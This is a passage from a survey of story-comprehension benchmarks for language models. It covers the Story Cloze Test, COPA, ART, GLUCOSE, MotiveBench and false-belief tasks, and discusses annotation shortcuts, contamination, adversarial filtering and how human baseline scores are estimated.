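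The extra instructions in the first method hardly helped. The ending-only classifier still scored 70.9%, compared with 69.5% for the second method. This is a little surprising, because Schwartz and colleagues had suggested that good instructions might be enough. They had tried their classifier on COPA, an older test in which a system chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event, and whose writers were told to be brief and avoid names and slang. It scored only 53.2%. But COPA has just 1,000 items, so the classifier also had less to learn from.

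Sharma and colleagues preferred the second method, and again kept only items on which three checkers agreed. The result was version 1.5, with 1,571 items in each of its two sets. Some scores changed a great deal:

| System | Original test | Version 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best earlier system | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Word similarity between story and ending | 53.9% | 59.4% |

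The system in the second row, from the University of Illinois, scored endings by how well they continued the story's events, emotions and topic. On the new items it did worse than a classifier that read no stories, even though its method sounds like following a story. The endings were part of the sequences it scored, so it could also pick up their biases.

An ending-only score of 64.4% is still well above chance. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that hidden patterns remained in the new endings and recommended that researchers report scores on both versions. These patterns may have arisen partly because the right endings now came from people finishing their own stories, while the wrong ones came from people editing someone else's sentence. The 2017 classifier had already detected a similar difference.

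### Pretrained models

In 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced OpenAI's first GPT model. The model was first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in more than 7,000 unpublished books. It was then fine-tuned, meaning trained briefly, on labeled examples from each test. For the Story Cloze Test, the model processed the story once with each ending and scored each version. Its accuracy was 86.5%; the previous record was 77.6%.

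Radford's group took this result, along with one on school reading exams, as evidence that the model could handle long-range context. The Story Cloze Test is weak evidence for this, because its stories are four short sentences long and systems had done well using only the last sentence.

Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, went further with BERT, a pretrained model from Google. Fine-tuned BERT scored 89.2% on the original test. With Diff-Net, an added component that compares the two endings with each other, it reached 90.1%, and 82.0% on version 1.5. They then removed or rearranged parts of the stories to see what the systems were using:

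| Input | Diff-Net without BERT, original test | BERT with Diff-Net, original test | BERT with Diff-Net, version 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole story | 77.8% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| First sentence removed | 76.6% | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| Fourth sentence removed | 76.5% | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| Sentences in random order | 77.6% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Endings only | 75.9% | 80.6% | 69.1% |

Without the stories, BERT still scored 80.6% on the original test, slightly above the human estimate of 78%. But the stories helped BERT much more than they had helped the older network. They cut BERT's error rate roughly in half, from 19.4% to 9.9%, while the older network's fell only from 24.1% to 22.2%. On version 1.5, the stories reduced BERT's error rate from 30.9% to 18.0%.

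Most of that benefit came from the fourth sentence. In one item, a girl named Janet trains hard for a wrestling meet, her opponent seems ready, and both try their hardest. In the fourth sentence, the match ends in a tie. The two possible endings are that Janet is content with the result or that she wins the first-place trophy, and the word "tie" is enough to choose the first. The system still has to relate the ending to something that happened, so this isn't exactly a shortcut, but the inference spans only two sentences and doesn't depend on the rest of the story.

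Because shuffling the sentences had a small effect, Cui and colleagues suspected that models treated them as separate clues rather than as events in time. That may be true, but the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model might be able to recover the original order from the content and use it. People can usually recover it. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues gave workers 50 randomly chosen ROCStories with their sentences in random order, the majority of workers restored the original order for 86% of the stories.

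### How researchers use the test in 2026

Researchers in 2026 mostly use the Story Cloze Test to compare experimental or fairly small models, not to judge whether the strongest models understand stories. Much of this work uses XStoryCloze, which extended the English test to other languages in 2022. Researchers usually test models without fine-tuning them. They compute the probability the model assigns to each ending given the story, and count the more probable ending as its answer.

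Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, ran it on two openly available models, with 1,511 items in each language, to see what happened when they disabled parts of the models that respond to narrative. Before they disabled anything, the scores were as follows:

| Model | English | Russian | Chinese | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
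| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 68.0% |

The stories are the same in every language, so the gap of 17 to 19 points between English and Hindi probably reflects knowledge of Hindi more than understanding of events. This makes the test useful for comparing how well a model knows different languages. However, XStoryCloze extends the 2016 items, and although translation should remove spelling patterns, clues such as negation and cheerfulness probably remain.

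The test is also used in speech research, where models learn from recorded speech instead of text. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, scored their models on two spoken versions, one with the original wrong endings and one with random endings from other stories. Their largest model, trained on six million hours of conversation, scored 90.5% with the random endings but only 63.2% with the original ones. With random endings, a model can often succeed by detecting a change of topic, as in the multiple-choice narrative cloze. Readers therefore need to know which wrong endings were used to interpret a speech model's "StoryCloze" score.

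Other work uses only the openings. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), a paper on a new kind of language model, researchers had several models continue 200 four-sentence openings and used Claude to pick the better of two continuations. This version has no right or wrong ending, so the old shortcut disappears, but the result depends on the judge.

### Shortcut, memory or competence?

A score of 85% or 90% could mean that a model has learned the habits of the people who wrote the endings, that it has seen the answers, or that it can tell how a simple story should end. The relative likelihood of these explanations has changed since 2017.

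The shortcut explains most of the 2017 systems' scores. These systems learned from labeled right and wrong endings and scored almost as well without the stories. The one system with published figures fell to near 60% when the endings were changed. Contamination is not a serious alternative explanation for these scores. It is also very unlikely to explain the first GPT's score, since that model learned from unpublished books before it was fine-tuned on the validation items.

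BERT did well on the endings alone and lost about eight points on version 1.5, but it also gained much more from the stories than earlier systems had. Its 82.0% on version 1.5 is unlikely to come from memorized answers, because the organizers kept the test answers private and scored submissions themselves. The rise in the ending-only score from about 72% to 80.6% could mean that BERT was better at detecting style, or that it used everyday knowledge, such as the fact that optometrists rarely hand out sneakers, as the person who got 78 out of 100 did.

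Models that take the test without fine-tuning haven't been shown which endings are wrong, and without those labels the endings seem to reveal much less about which one is right. The simple language model of Cai and colleagues scored 54.6% by picking the more probable ending. Higuchi and colleagues got the same score from a text model with 1.2 billion parameters, which read the stories as well as the endings but had learned only from transcripts of audiobooks. Gemma-2-2B, a little more than twice that size, scored 82.7% by a similar method. The better explanation for this gap is that Gemma learned from much larger and more varied text. The way workers wrote the wrong endings can hardly account for it, because both models faced the same kind of endings and neither had trained on them.

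That text could also be contaminated with the test items, which have been available online since 2016. Training on the items with their answers would lead a model to assign higher probability to the right endings. The lower scores in Hindi don't rule this out, since a model could have memorized the English items but not the translations.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examines the same question on other language tests. Models that appeared to have had more exposure to a test were not consistently more or less robust when its items were altered. The paper treats this as evidence against memorization as the main explanation, but not as proof that the models had never seen the tests, because signs of exposure are unreliable when the training data is secret. Its most important comparison uses items written for the study. The paper also gives a warning about removing shortcuts that applies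 directly to the Story Cloze Test. Even if a test keeps only the items that an ending-only classifier gets wrong, a stronger classifier may still find clues in them.

Competence is probably the main reason current models do well. Llama-3.1-8B is small by today's standards, and it would be odd if much stronger models couldn't tell that Karen and her roommate were likely to become friends. To measure how much of the score comes from competence, researchers would need to test each model on new stories with edited endings, with and without the openings. They would also need items in which the first three sentences matter, because a model can answer most of the existing ones by connecting the ending to the sentence before it.

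## Inferring causes and effects

Some tests ask directly what caused an event in a story, or what followed from it. To write these questions and grade the answers, test makers need a way to decide whether one event caused another.

### Causal networks

Psychologists usually decide whether one event in a story caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first, if the story's circumstances were otherwise the same. If the answer is no, they draw an arrow from the first event to the second. Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek used this counterfactual test in the 1980s to turn whole stories into causal networks.

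*GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a story in which Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He swerves, falls off and skins his knee.

If the car hadn't turned, Gage would have had no reason to swerve, so an arrow runs from the car to the swerve. Without the swerve he would have stayed on the bike, and without the fall his knee would have been fine, so the chain continues from the swerve to the fall to the knee. Gage could not have swerved on a bike, or fallen off it, if he hadn't been riding, so arrows also run from the riding to the swerve and to the fall. No arrow runs from the riding to the car, because the driver would presumably have turned anyway.

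The swerve and the fall each have three arrows, and the car and the knee have one each. In experiments, readers remembered events with many causal connections better, and rated them as more important, than events with few. This suggests that readers keep track of something like the network.

The arrows represent different kinds of causal relation. *The Mental Representation of Narrative Texts as Networks* (Tapiero, van den Broek and Quintana, 2002) distinguishes physical causes, motivation, psychological causes and enablement. The fall physically causes the skinned knee, while riding the bike only enables the fall. The paper also separates necessity, which the counterfactual question tests, from sufficiency. The car's turn was necessary for the fall but not sufficient, since most cyclists who swerve don't fall.

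The counterfactual test has known weaknesses. It counts too many things as causes, since Gage would also have been unhurt if nobody had ever taught him to ride. It can also miss a real cause. If the road was so icy that he would have fallen anyway, the swerve fails the test even if it threw him off. Readers may also disagree about what would have happened. Hamilton and colleagues classify causality as "perspectival", meaning that questions about it can have a range of acceptable answers. A benchmark item normally needs one right answer, so benchmark makers put a lot of work into finding items on which people agree.

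### Choosing the likelier cause or effect

Each item in COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (2011), consists of a one-sentence premise and two options, and the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of the premise. In one item, a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. According to *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), item writers create the incorrect option by describing an event with no clear causal relation to the premise.

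This makes association useful, since hammers and broken toes often appear in the same text. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, list earlier programs that relied on PMI, the measure of co-occurrence behind the first narrative cloze programs. The best of them scored 71.4%. Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which scored 76.5%, and RoBERTa, an improved version, which scored 87.7%. People scored 100% on a sample of 100 items, where the answer to each was the majority vote of three workers. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* says that researchers considered COPA difficult "until only recently".

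To check for shortcuts, Kavumba and colleagues gave RoBERTa the two options without the premise. It scored 59.6%, so the options contained clues, although Schwartz and colleagues had found almost none with a simpler classifier. Some of the clues were ordinary words. In 106 of the 500 training items, "a" appeared in only one of the options, and that option was right 57.5% of the time. An option that contained "the" was right only 38.8% of the time. A program that chose the option with "a" in those 106 items and guessed on the rest would score below 52%, but combining many weak clues raises the score further, as with the Story Cloze endings.

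Balanced COPA was their remedy. For each training item they wrote a mirrored twin, with the same options and a new premise that reverses the answer:

| Premise | She was in a good mood | She was nervous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman hummed to herself. | Right | Wrong |
| The woman trembled. | Wrong | Right |

Every option is now right once and wrong once, so a model that looks only at the options can learn nothing from them. The change removed the model's chance to learn the shortcut without making the test harder, since the 500 test items stayed the same. In the results below, the "easy" items are the 190 that the options-only model got right in all three runs, and the "hard" items are the other 310.

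| Model | Training set | All test items | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

When trained on the original set, BERT scored 12 points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones. The gap disappeared when it was trained on the balanced set, so BERT had clearly been relying on single words. However, its overall score fell by only two points, so it could do most of the task without them. RoBERTa's score rose slightly.

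Mirroring doesn't remove associations between the premise and the options. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reprints an item in which the narrator's body casts a shadow over the grass, and the two possible causes are that the sun was rising or that somebody cut the grass. The mirrored premise is that the garden looked well-groomed. A model that associates gardens with cut grass will get the mirrored item right without knowing which event caused which.

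*Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) made this harder by using distractors that would correctly answer the opposite question. If an item asks why the man broke his toe, the distractor might be that he went to the hospital. Both options are closely associated with a broken toe, so a system has to identify which one came before it. People scored about as well on these items as on the originals.

### Explaining a gap

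COPA's premises are too short to be stories. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a test called ART from longer material. They took the first and last sentences of stories in ROCStories and asked which of two explanations better accounts for what happened in between. Inferring the most plausible explanation for observations is called abductive inference.

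In one example, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Two possible explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the store had only corn tortillas. If a system compares the explanations with each sentence separately, it may well choose the rude cashier, because rudeness frustrates far more shoppers than the choice of tortillas does. The corn tortillas are the better explanation when the system considers Carl's frustration together with what he came for.

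ART has over 20,000 pairs of sentences and more than 200,000 explanations. People chose the right explanation for 91.4% of the test items, again by majority vote. The best fine-tuned version of BERT scored 68.9%. Tests that gave BERT only part of the input suggest that it seldom did the kind of reasoning that Carl's story requires. It scored 59.5% with only the explanations, 63.5% with the first sentence added, and 66.6% with the last sentence added instead. Giving it both sentences raised its score only about two points above what it got with the last one.

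The items are part of the reason. Workers examined 1,000 of them to see what was wrong with the worse explanation. In 78%, it clashed with one of the two sentences. In the other 22%, it made a coherent but less likely story, and BERT scored only 62.5% on these items.

Bhagavatula and colleagues also had systems write their own explanations. Judges accepted 96% of the explanations written by people and 45% of those from the best model, a version of GPT-2 with added commonsense knowledge.

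### Adversarial filtering

BERT scored over 88% on ART before Bhagavatula and colleagues changed the options. They used adversarial filtering, in which a chosen model helps to select the test items. In the simplest version, test makers delete the items that the model finds easy. For ART, workers had written about four good and nine bad explanations per story, so the program could swap easy pairs for harder ones:

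1. It divided the items at random into two groups and trained BERT on one of them.
2. BERT chose between the two explanations for each item in the other group.
3. Where BERT chose correctly, the program usually replaced the pair with another pair for the same story that BERT found harder.
4. The program repeated these steps 50 times, making fewer replacements in later rounds.

The method is useful because it can remove shortcuts nobody has noticed. If a quirk in the wording makes a pair easy for BERT, the method will probably remove that pair.

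The objection is that the program doesn't identify why a pair is easy for the model. One explanation may just be much better than the other. The program is also more likely to keep pairs that the model gets wrong, including any where the explanation labeled bad is a good one. As a result, the test partly measures how much a system differs from the model used for filtering.

Bhagavatula and colleagues provided evidence on this themselves by filtering once with the first GPT model and once with BERT:

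| System tested | Filtered with GPT | Filtered with BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| BERT, each sentence considered separately | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| BERT, both sentences considered together | 72.0% | 68.6% |

GPT did little better than guessing on the items it had helped to select. The comparison between two versions of BERT is more worrying, because the choice of filter would change a researcher's conclusion about which design to use. The version that considered both sentences together scored almost seven points higher than the other after filtering with GPT, but no higher after filtering with BERT.

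Some of the added difficulty carries over to other models. GPT scored 80% before any filtering and 63.1% on the items selected with BERT. But the options were chosen to be hard for BERT in particular, so much of the reported 22.5-point gap between people and BERT probably comes from the filtering, although people might also have scored higher on the unfiltered pairs.

Researchers still use ART. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason abductively, includes 400 ART items as a conventional test. BERT's weaknesses in 2019 therefore still shape a benchmark used to test models that have little in common with BERT.

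### Unstated causes in blogs

ROCStories are tidy because their writers followed instructions. *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) instead uses personal blogs, where writers leave out whatever they think is obvious. Crowdworkers wrote 35,588 four-option questions about short passages from these blogs. The questions are mostly about causes, effects, motives and likely facts.

In one passage, the narrator clears old food out of two cupboards and mentions that Dustin's parents like to drop off boxes of food. The question is why the narrator decided to clean the cupboards. The right answer is that more food was coming and they needed room. An older system picked the answer that the narrator and Dustin had split up and his old stuff had to go, an option that repeats more words from the passage. BERT chose the answer that the narrator was tired of having food in the house.

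People scored 94% on a sample of 200 questions, and the best system, a modified BERT, scored 68.4%. The human figure is the majority vote of three workers, which is usually more accurate than a single reader. Ordinary BERT's scores with parts of the items withheld were as follows:

| Input | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% |
| No question | 64.5% |
| No passage | 55.9% |
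| Options only | 40.3% |

Without the passage, BERT still scored well above the 25% expected by chance, and adding the passage raised its score by 11 points. More surprisingly, adding the question raised it by less than three. Huang and colleagues explain that the questions fall into only a few types, such as what happened next, so a model can often guess the question from the passage and the options.

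### Rewriting a story after one fact changes

A system that has to write its own answer can't use clues in multiple-choice options. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced TimeTravel, which gives a system a five-sentence story and a replacement for its second sentence. The system has to rewrite the last three sentences to fit the new fact, changing as little as possible. If Pierre dresses as a werewolf for Halloween instead of a vampire, the story has to lose his black cape but can keep his love of Halloween. This applies the counterfactual test to a whole story, because the system has to work out which later events depended on the changed fact.

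Workers wrote 29,849 new endings for stories from ROCStories. Qin and colleagues then had people rate 100 endings from each of 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, as well as 100 by people, on a three-point scale. These are the average ratings for two versions of GPT-2 and for people:

| Writer | Fits the first sentence | Keeps the original plot | Respects the new fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, trained on ordinary stories | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
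| GPT-2, trained on rewritten endings | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| People | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 |

The first version of GPT-2 did not see the original ending, so it had little chance of preserving the plot. The second version saw the ending and tended to copy it. In one original story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer game, apologizes, and plays the best game of his life. The new fact is that he has left school and taken up the guitar. GPT-2 kept the events and changed the nouns, so that Rob trips over the guitar during the song, apologizes to "the other person", and plays the best song of his life.

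Automatic scoring favored systems that repeated the original ending, because most of the reference endings repeat much of it too. On BLEU, a formula that counts the runs of words a text shares with reference answers, the best model scored 80.1 and people scored 65.1. Judged by BLEU alone, this 2018 model was better than people at a task it mostly failed. BLEU scores rose with the ratings for keeping the plot (a correlation of 0.68) but fell slightly as the ratings for respecting the new fact rose (−0.18).

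In 2026 researchers still use TimeTravel to develop methods for rewriting stories, as in *DTO* (2026) and *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026).

### Writing out explanations

GLUCOSE, the source of Gage's story, comes closest to requiring systems to produce the causal network itself. A system receives a story with one sentence marked and must explain that sentence along ten fixed dimensions. Five cover what led to the event: an earlier event, an emotion or basic drive, a location, a possession, or some other attribute. The other five cover the event's effects in the same categories. Each explanation pairs a statement about the story with a general rule. For Gage's swerve, the statement about his drive is that he wants safety, and the rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous.

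Mostafazadeh and colleagues collected about 670,000 statements and rules from 371 workers, covering 4,881 stories. They had begun with 18 dimensions and kept the ten that workers could reliably tell apart. Among other changes, they merged causing with enabling, because workers disagreed so much about the difference. Ordinary readers evidently don't draw this distinction consistently, although Tapiero and colleagues treat it as basic.

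For the test, Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only cases where three workers had written nearly the same explanation. Judges then rated answers from 0 to 3. GPT-2 without fine-tuning averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 on the statements, depending on the dimension. T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, did much better after fine-tuning on GLUCOSE. On attributes that made an event possible, T5 and people both scored 2.5. On changes in a character's or object's other properties, T5 scored 2.5 and people scored 3.0. On the general rules for that dimension, T5 scored 1.7 and people scored 2.7.

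The human scores come from those reference answers, so, as with the Story Cloze Test, the agreement filter probably raised them.

Even so, the reference answer isn't always the only good one. In one story, Karen makes a pan of lasagna and takes it to a party, nobody wants any, and she eats it for a week. When asked what making the lasagna led to, a worker wrote that Karen brought it to a party, and T5 wrote that she ate it for a week. Both answers pass the counterfactual test. The worker gave the more direct effect, though T5's answer is arguably the point of the story.

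### Order of telling and general knowledge

In most of these items, the cause in the story is also the usual cause in real life, so a model can answer from general knowledge. For *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) wrote stories in which the cause differs from the usual one.

They started from a chain of events and had a language model write a sentence for each link, stating outright that one event led to the next. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B whether one event in the chain had caused another, directly or indirectly. Their main results are for GPT-4o.

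One experiment changed only the order in which events were told. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reversed story begins with the fundraiser, then explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and mentions the exhibition last. GPT-4o did very well when causes came first, but its accuracy fell when effects came first, and fell further as the chains grew longer. It often assumed that the event mentioned first was the cause. This would be a serious handicap with real fiction such as detective stories, which usually present a death before explaining what led to it.

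Another experiment set the story against general knowledge. In one story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which sharpens her thinking. According to the story, the job did lead to her happiness, but a model that answers from general knowledge will say that it didn't. Yamin and colleagues repeated this with causal links taken from the web, such as a chain leading from streambank erosion to higher prices. Some of the stories were written by a model, and others joined existing sentences from web pages. The columns below show accuracy when the model answered directly, when it reasoned step by step first, and when it put all the events in causal order and a program read the answer from its list:

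| Stories | Direct answer | Step by step | From the ordered list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written, usual causes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, unusual causes | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, usual causes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, unusual causes | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The last column suggests that the model could extract the causal order from the story but often didn't use it when answering. In the reversed stories, the list's advantage disappeared when Yamin and colleagues gave it back to the model along with the story.

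However, some of that advantage may come from the format. The instructions required the model to arrange every event in a single chain, which rules out the answer that two events are unrelated. General knowledge suggests that answer for erosion and prices.

The human comparison is similarly limited, because it doesn't show how people would answer the direct questions. Researchers who had not seen the original chains reconstructed 98 out of 100 correctly from the stories. This shows that the stories were clear, but the task resembles the ordered list, on which the model also did well.

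The web sentences are weaker evidence than the model-written stories because they don't always form one story. In one chain, bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger. But the sentence about bad credit describes a lender who turns down a loan, and the one about anger describes a bully who resents rejection. A reader could reasonably deny that the bankruptcy made anybody angry, but that answer would count as a mistake. The fall from 99.8% to 67.2% on continuous stories is stronger evidence.

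All three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores therefore don't show how well current models would do. The reversed stories are still a useful way to test current models, because both versions contain the same events and causal links. If a model does worse on one version, the plausibility of the events can't be the reason.

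## Inferring what characters want and believe

In one of the ROCStories, Rudy is convinced that all bottled water tastes the same. He buys several popular brands, sets them out on a table at home and spends hours tasting them one at a time. In the end he decides that they taste different after all. His reason for going shopping is not in the text, but almost any reader can supply it by working upward from what he does:

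| Step | In Rudy's story |
| --- | --- |
| Action | He buys several brands of water. |
| Plan | He will taste them side by side, so he needs several at once. |
| Goal | He wants to settle whether they taste the same. |
| Motive | He is curious, or he likes being right. |

This is purposive inference, which PAM carried out at Yale with hand-written plans. It becomes less certain as it moves from plan to goal to motive. The plan is almost certain, since the tasting comes next. The goal is slightly less certain, because a man who is already convinced may want to demonstrate his point rather than test it. The story gives almost no evidence for choosing between the two motives, so two people who understood it equally well could disagree about them.

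The inference also depends on what Rudy believes. If he already thought the brands differed, the same purchases would suggest he was looking for his favorite. Physical causes don't depend on belief in this way, since Gage's fall skins his knee whatever he believes.

### Labeling motives line by line

*Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) introduced StoryCommonsense, a dataset of 15,000 ROCStories that online workers annotated line by line. Workers first decided whether a character was acting on purpose in a given line. Someone who trips, for example, has no motive for tripping. If the action was intentional, other workers wrote a short explanation of it.

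For the one-third of the stories set aside for development and testing, three workers also matched each explanation to labels from two psychological theories. Abraham Maslow's theory has five broad needs, such as love, and Steven Reiss's supplied 19 narrower motives, such as family, food and rest. Workers also labeled emotional reactions, even for characters the line doesn't mention. For example, when a story reveals that the narrator's cousin is a slob, the narrator is presumably annoyed.

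Pairs of workers agreed on whether a given Maslow label applied 77% of the time. However, most labels don't apply to most lines, so workers would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only about 0.3 for Maslow's needs and 0.24 for Reiss's motives. Rashkin and colleagues pointed out that alpha treats all disagreements alike, but most of the workers' disagreements were between similar motives, such as rest and serenity.

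A system has to decide which labels apply to a character in a line. Its score, F1, combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The best networks reached an F1 of 35 for Maslow's needs and 25 for Reiss's motives, compared with 13 and 3 for random labels. Models did better when given earlier lines about the character. In a story about a canceled flight, a model without those lines predicted the same emotions for a passenger, his wife and the pilot. With them, it correctly predicted that the couple would be sad and the pilot would not react.

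These are small networks from 2018, and current models would probably do better. But with agreement this low, even an excellent reader would often differ from the answer key.

### Answering "why" in free text

A test can avoid fixed labels by letting people give reasons in their own words. For *TellMeWhy*, Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021) used software to turn actions in ROCStories into questions, such as "Why did Cam order a pizza?" Three workers answered each question. The dataset has 30,519 questions about 9,636 stories.

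For 28.8% of the questions, at least two of the three workers said the answer was not in the story. The share was 55% for questions about a story's first action, which no earlier event explains.

The three answers usually differed in wording, but new workers who checked the answers to 464 of the questions accepted 95.5% as valid. Agreement among these workers was high (0.81 on another chance-corrected scale). Comparing this with StoryCommonsense suggests that people find it much easier to recognize an acceptable reason than to settle on the same one.

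The models did badly, partly because they copied. In 59% of the answers from a fine-tuned version of T5, more than nine-tenths of the words came from the story, compared with 35% of people's answers. Human judges rated T5 and a related model well below people, and lower still when the answer was not in the text. Automatic scores correlated only weakly with the judges' ratings, so testing a new model on these questions requires human graders.

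A question may require little understanding of a story even when the text doesn't state the answer. A reader could guess that Cam ordered a pizza because he was hungry, since that is a good answer for nearly anyone who orders a pizza. Asking why Rudy went shopping is a better test, because nobody would guess that the reason was a taste test without the rest of the story. Asking the questions without the stories would help separate the two kinds.

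### Reading intentions from moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a hinged door. Viewers described the shapes as characters with goals, emotions and relationships. Triangle-COPA tests this kind of interpretation with 100 two-option items about similar scenes. The human score is 100% because the benchmark, like the Story Cloze Test, includes only items on which all the raters agreed.

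The system gets a description of the scene in English and in logical notation instead of a film. In one example, a circle runs up and pushes a small triangle, and a big triangle then chases the circle. The system has to say whether the big triangle is angry or wants to greet a friend.

In 2016 Gordon, in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, described a program that looks for the most probable set of assumptions that would explain everything in the scene. Its rules allow several explanations for a chase, including a game of tag, anger and an attempted robbery. Anger leads to a chase with a probability of 0.2, and somebody who likes the victim of an attack gets angry at the attacker with a probability of 0.9. The program multiplies these by the probabilities of its other assumptions:

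0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.000054

The result is tiny but larger than that of any rival explanation, so the program answers that the big triangle is angry. One advantage of this method is that anyone can see the steps that lead from the chase to the motive.

The program solved 91 of the 100 items. Gordon had written 136 rules by hand for these particular questions and estimated the probabilities himself, and he acknowledged that the score was due in large part to this work. As with SAM, the score doesn't show how the program would handle scenes he had not prepared for.

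Seven of the nine failures involved how characters would feel after an event, such as a big triangle pulling apart a circle and a small triangle that are hugging. The program reasons backward from events to their explanations, but the logical notation for these seven items did not include any feelings for it to explain.

### MotiveBench and the missing human score

Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) built *MotiveBench* to offer richer situations than a five-sentence story or a pair of triangles. They used language models to draft 200 scenarios from invented character profiles, product reviews and blog posts, then revised the questions by hand. Each scenario has three six-option questions, one on a character's motive, one on the character's likely behavior and one on both. In one scenario, an astrophysicist gives up rest to prepare a keynote speech and seems unusually anxious. The right answer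 is that she worries about falling short of the audience's standards, not that she hopes for research funding.

Fifteen annotators checked the questions, with five answering each one. The most common answer matched the original key on 93% of questions, and Yong and colleagues corrected the key for the rest to match the consensus.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models tested, at 80.9%, but Yong and colleagues concluded that even the most advanced models fell short of human-like reasoning about motives. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 76.3%, perhaps because the consensus reflects people's quick judgments. Across ten of the stronger models, scores were lowest for motives involving love and belonging.

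The conclusion about human-like reasoning depends on an unusual scoring rule. A scenario counts as correct only if the model gets all three questions right. A model that answers 93% of individual questions correctly would therefore score about 80% if its mistakes were spread at random.

No person took the test under this rule, because each annotator saw only one question per scenario, but their scores can be roughly estimated from how often they agreed. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 82.5% of questions, and at least three agreed on 98.2%, so an average annotator chose the most popular answer between 76% and 93% of the time. If mistakes were again spread at random, that annotator would score between about 43% and 80% under the three-question rule. GPT-4o may well have matched the annotators' consensus as closely as a typical annotator did.

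Some of GPT-4o's mistakes are also debatable. In one item, a country singer with strong ties to her community has been visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas, and the question is what she will do next and why. The consensus answer is that she will write a ballad about the experience to deepen her connection with the community. GPT-4o chose a benefit concert for local causes. Hamilton and colleagues classify motivation, like causality, as perspectival, and this item illustrates why.

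### False-belief stories

Questions about belief can have firmer answers. In a false-belief story, a character acts on something the reader knows to be untrue. Psychologists use such stories to test children's theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. The two classic types are:

- **Unexpected transfer:** Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look.
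- **Unexpected contents:** A crayon box contains candy. The child has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it.

A child who answers with the real location or contents has not separated the character's knowledge from their own.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models stories of both types. Soon after the first version appeared in February 2023, critics pointed out that a model could succeed just by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore added controls in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the unexpected-contents stories, the character looks inside the container first, the label is accurate, or somebody tells the character what the container holds.

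The final version has 40 tasks. Each consists of one false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and versions of all four with the objects swapped. The model answers two questions about each story, one about the facts and one about the belief, and must get all 16 right to solve the task. A model that picked at random between the two objects would solve one task in 65,536.

GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Kosinski compared the overall result to that of six-year-olds, but the comparison is loose because those children had taken other tests in earlier studies. The controls are stronger evidence because they rule out several simple strategies.

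### Small changes that reverse the answer

Before Kosinski added these controls, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had tried changing the stories. Here is one of them with its altered twin, in slightly shortened form:

| | Original | Altered twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | A bag of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". | Same |
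| Change | Sam finds the bag and can't see inside. | The bag is clear plastic, and Sam finds it. |
| Ending | She reads the label. | Same |
| Sam should believe it contains | Chocolate | Popcorn |
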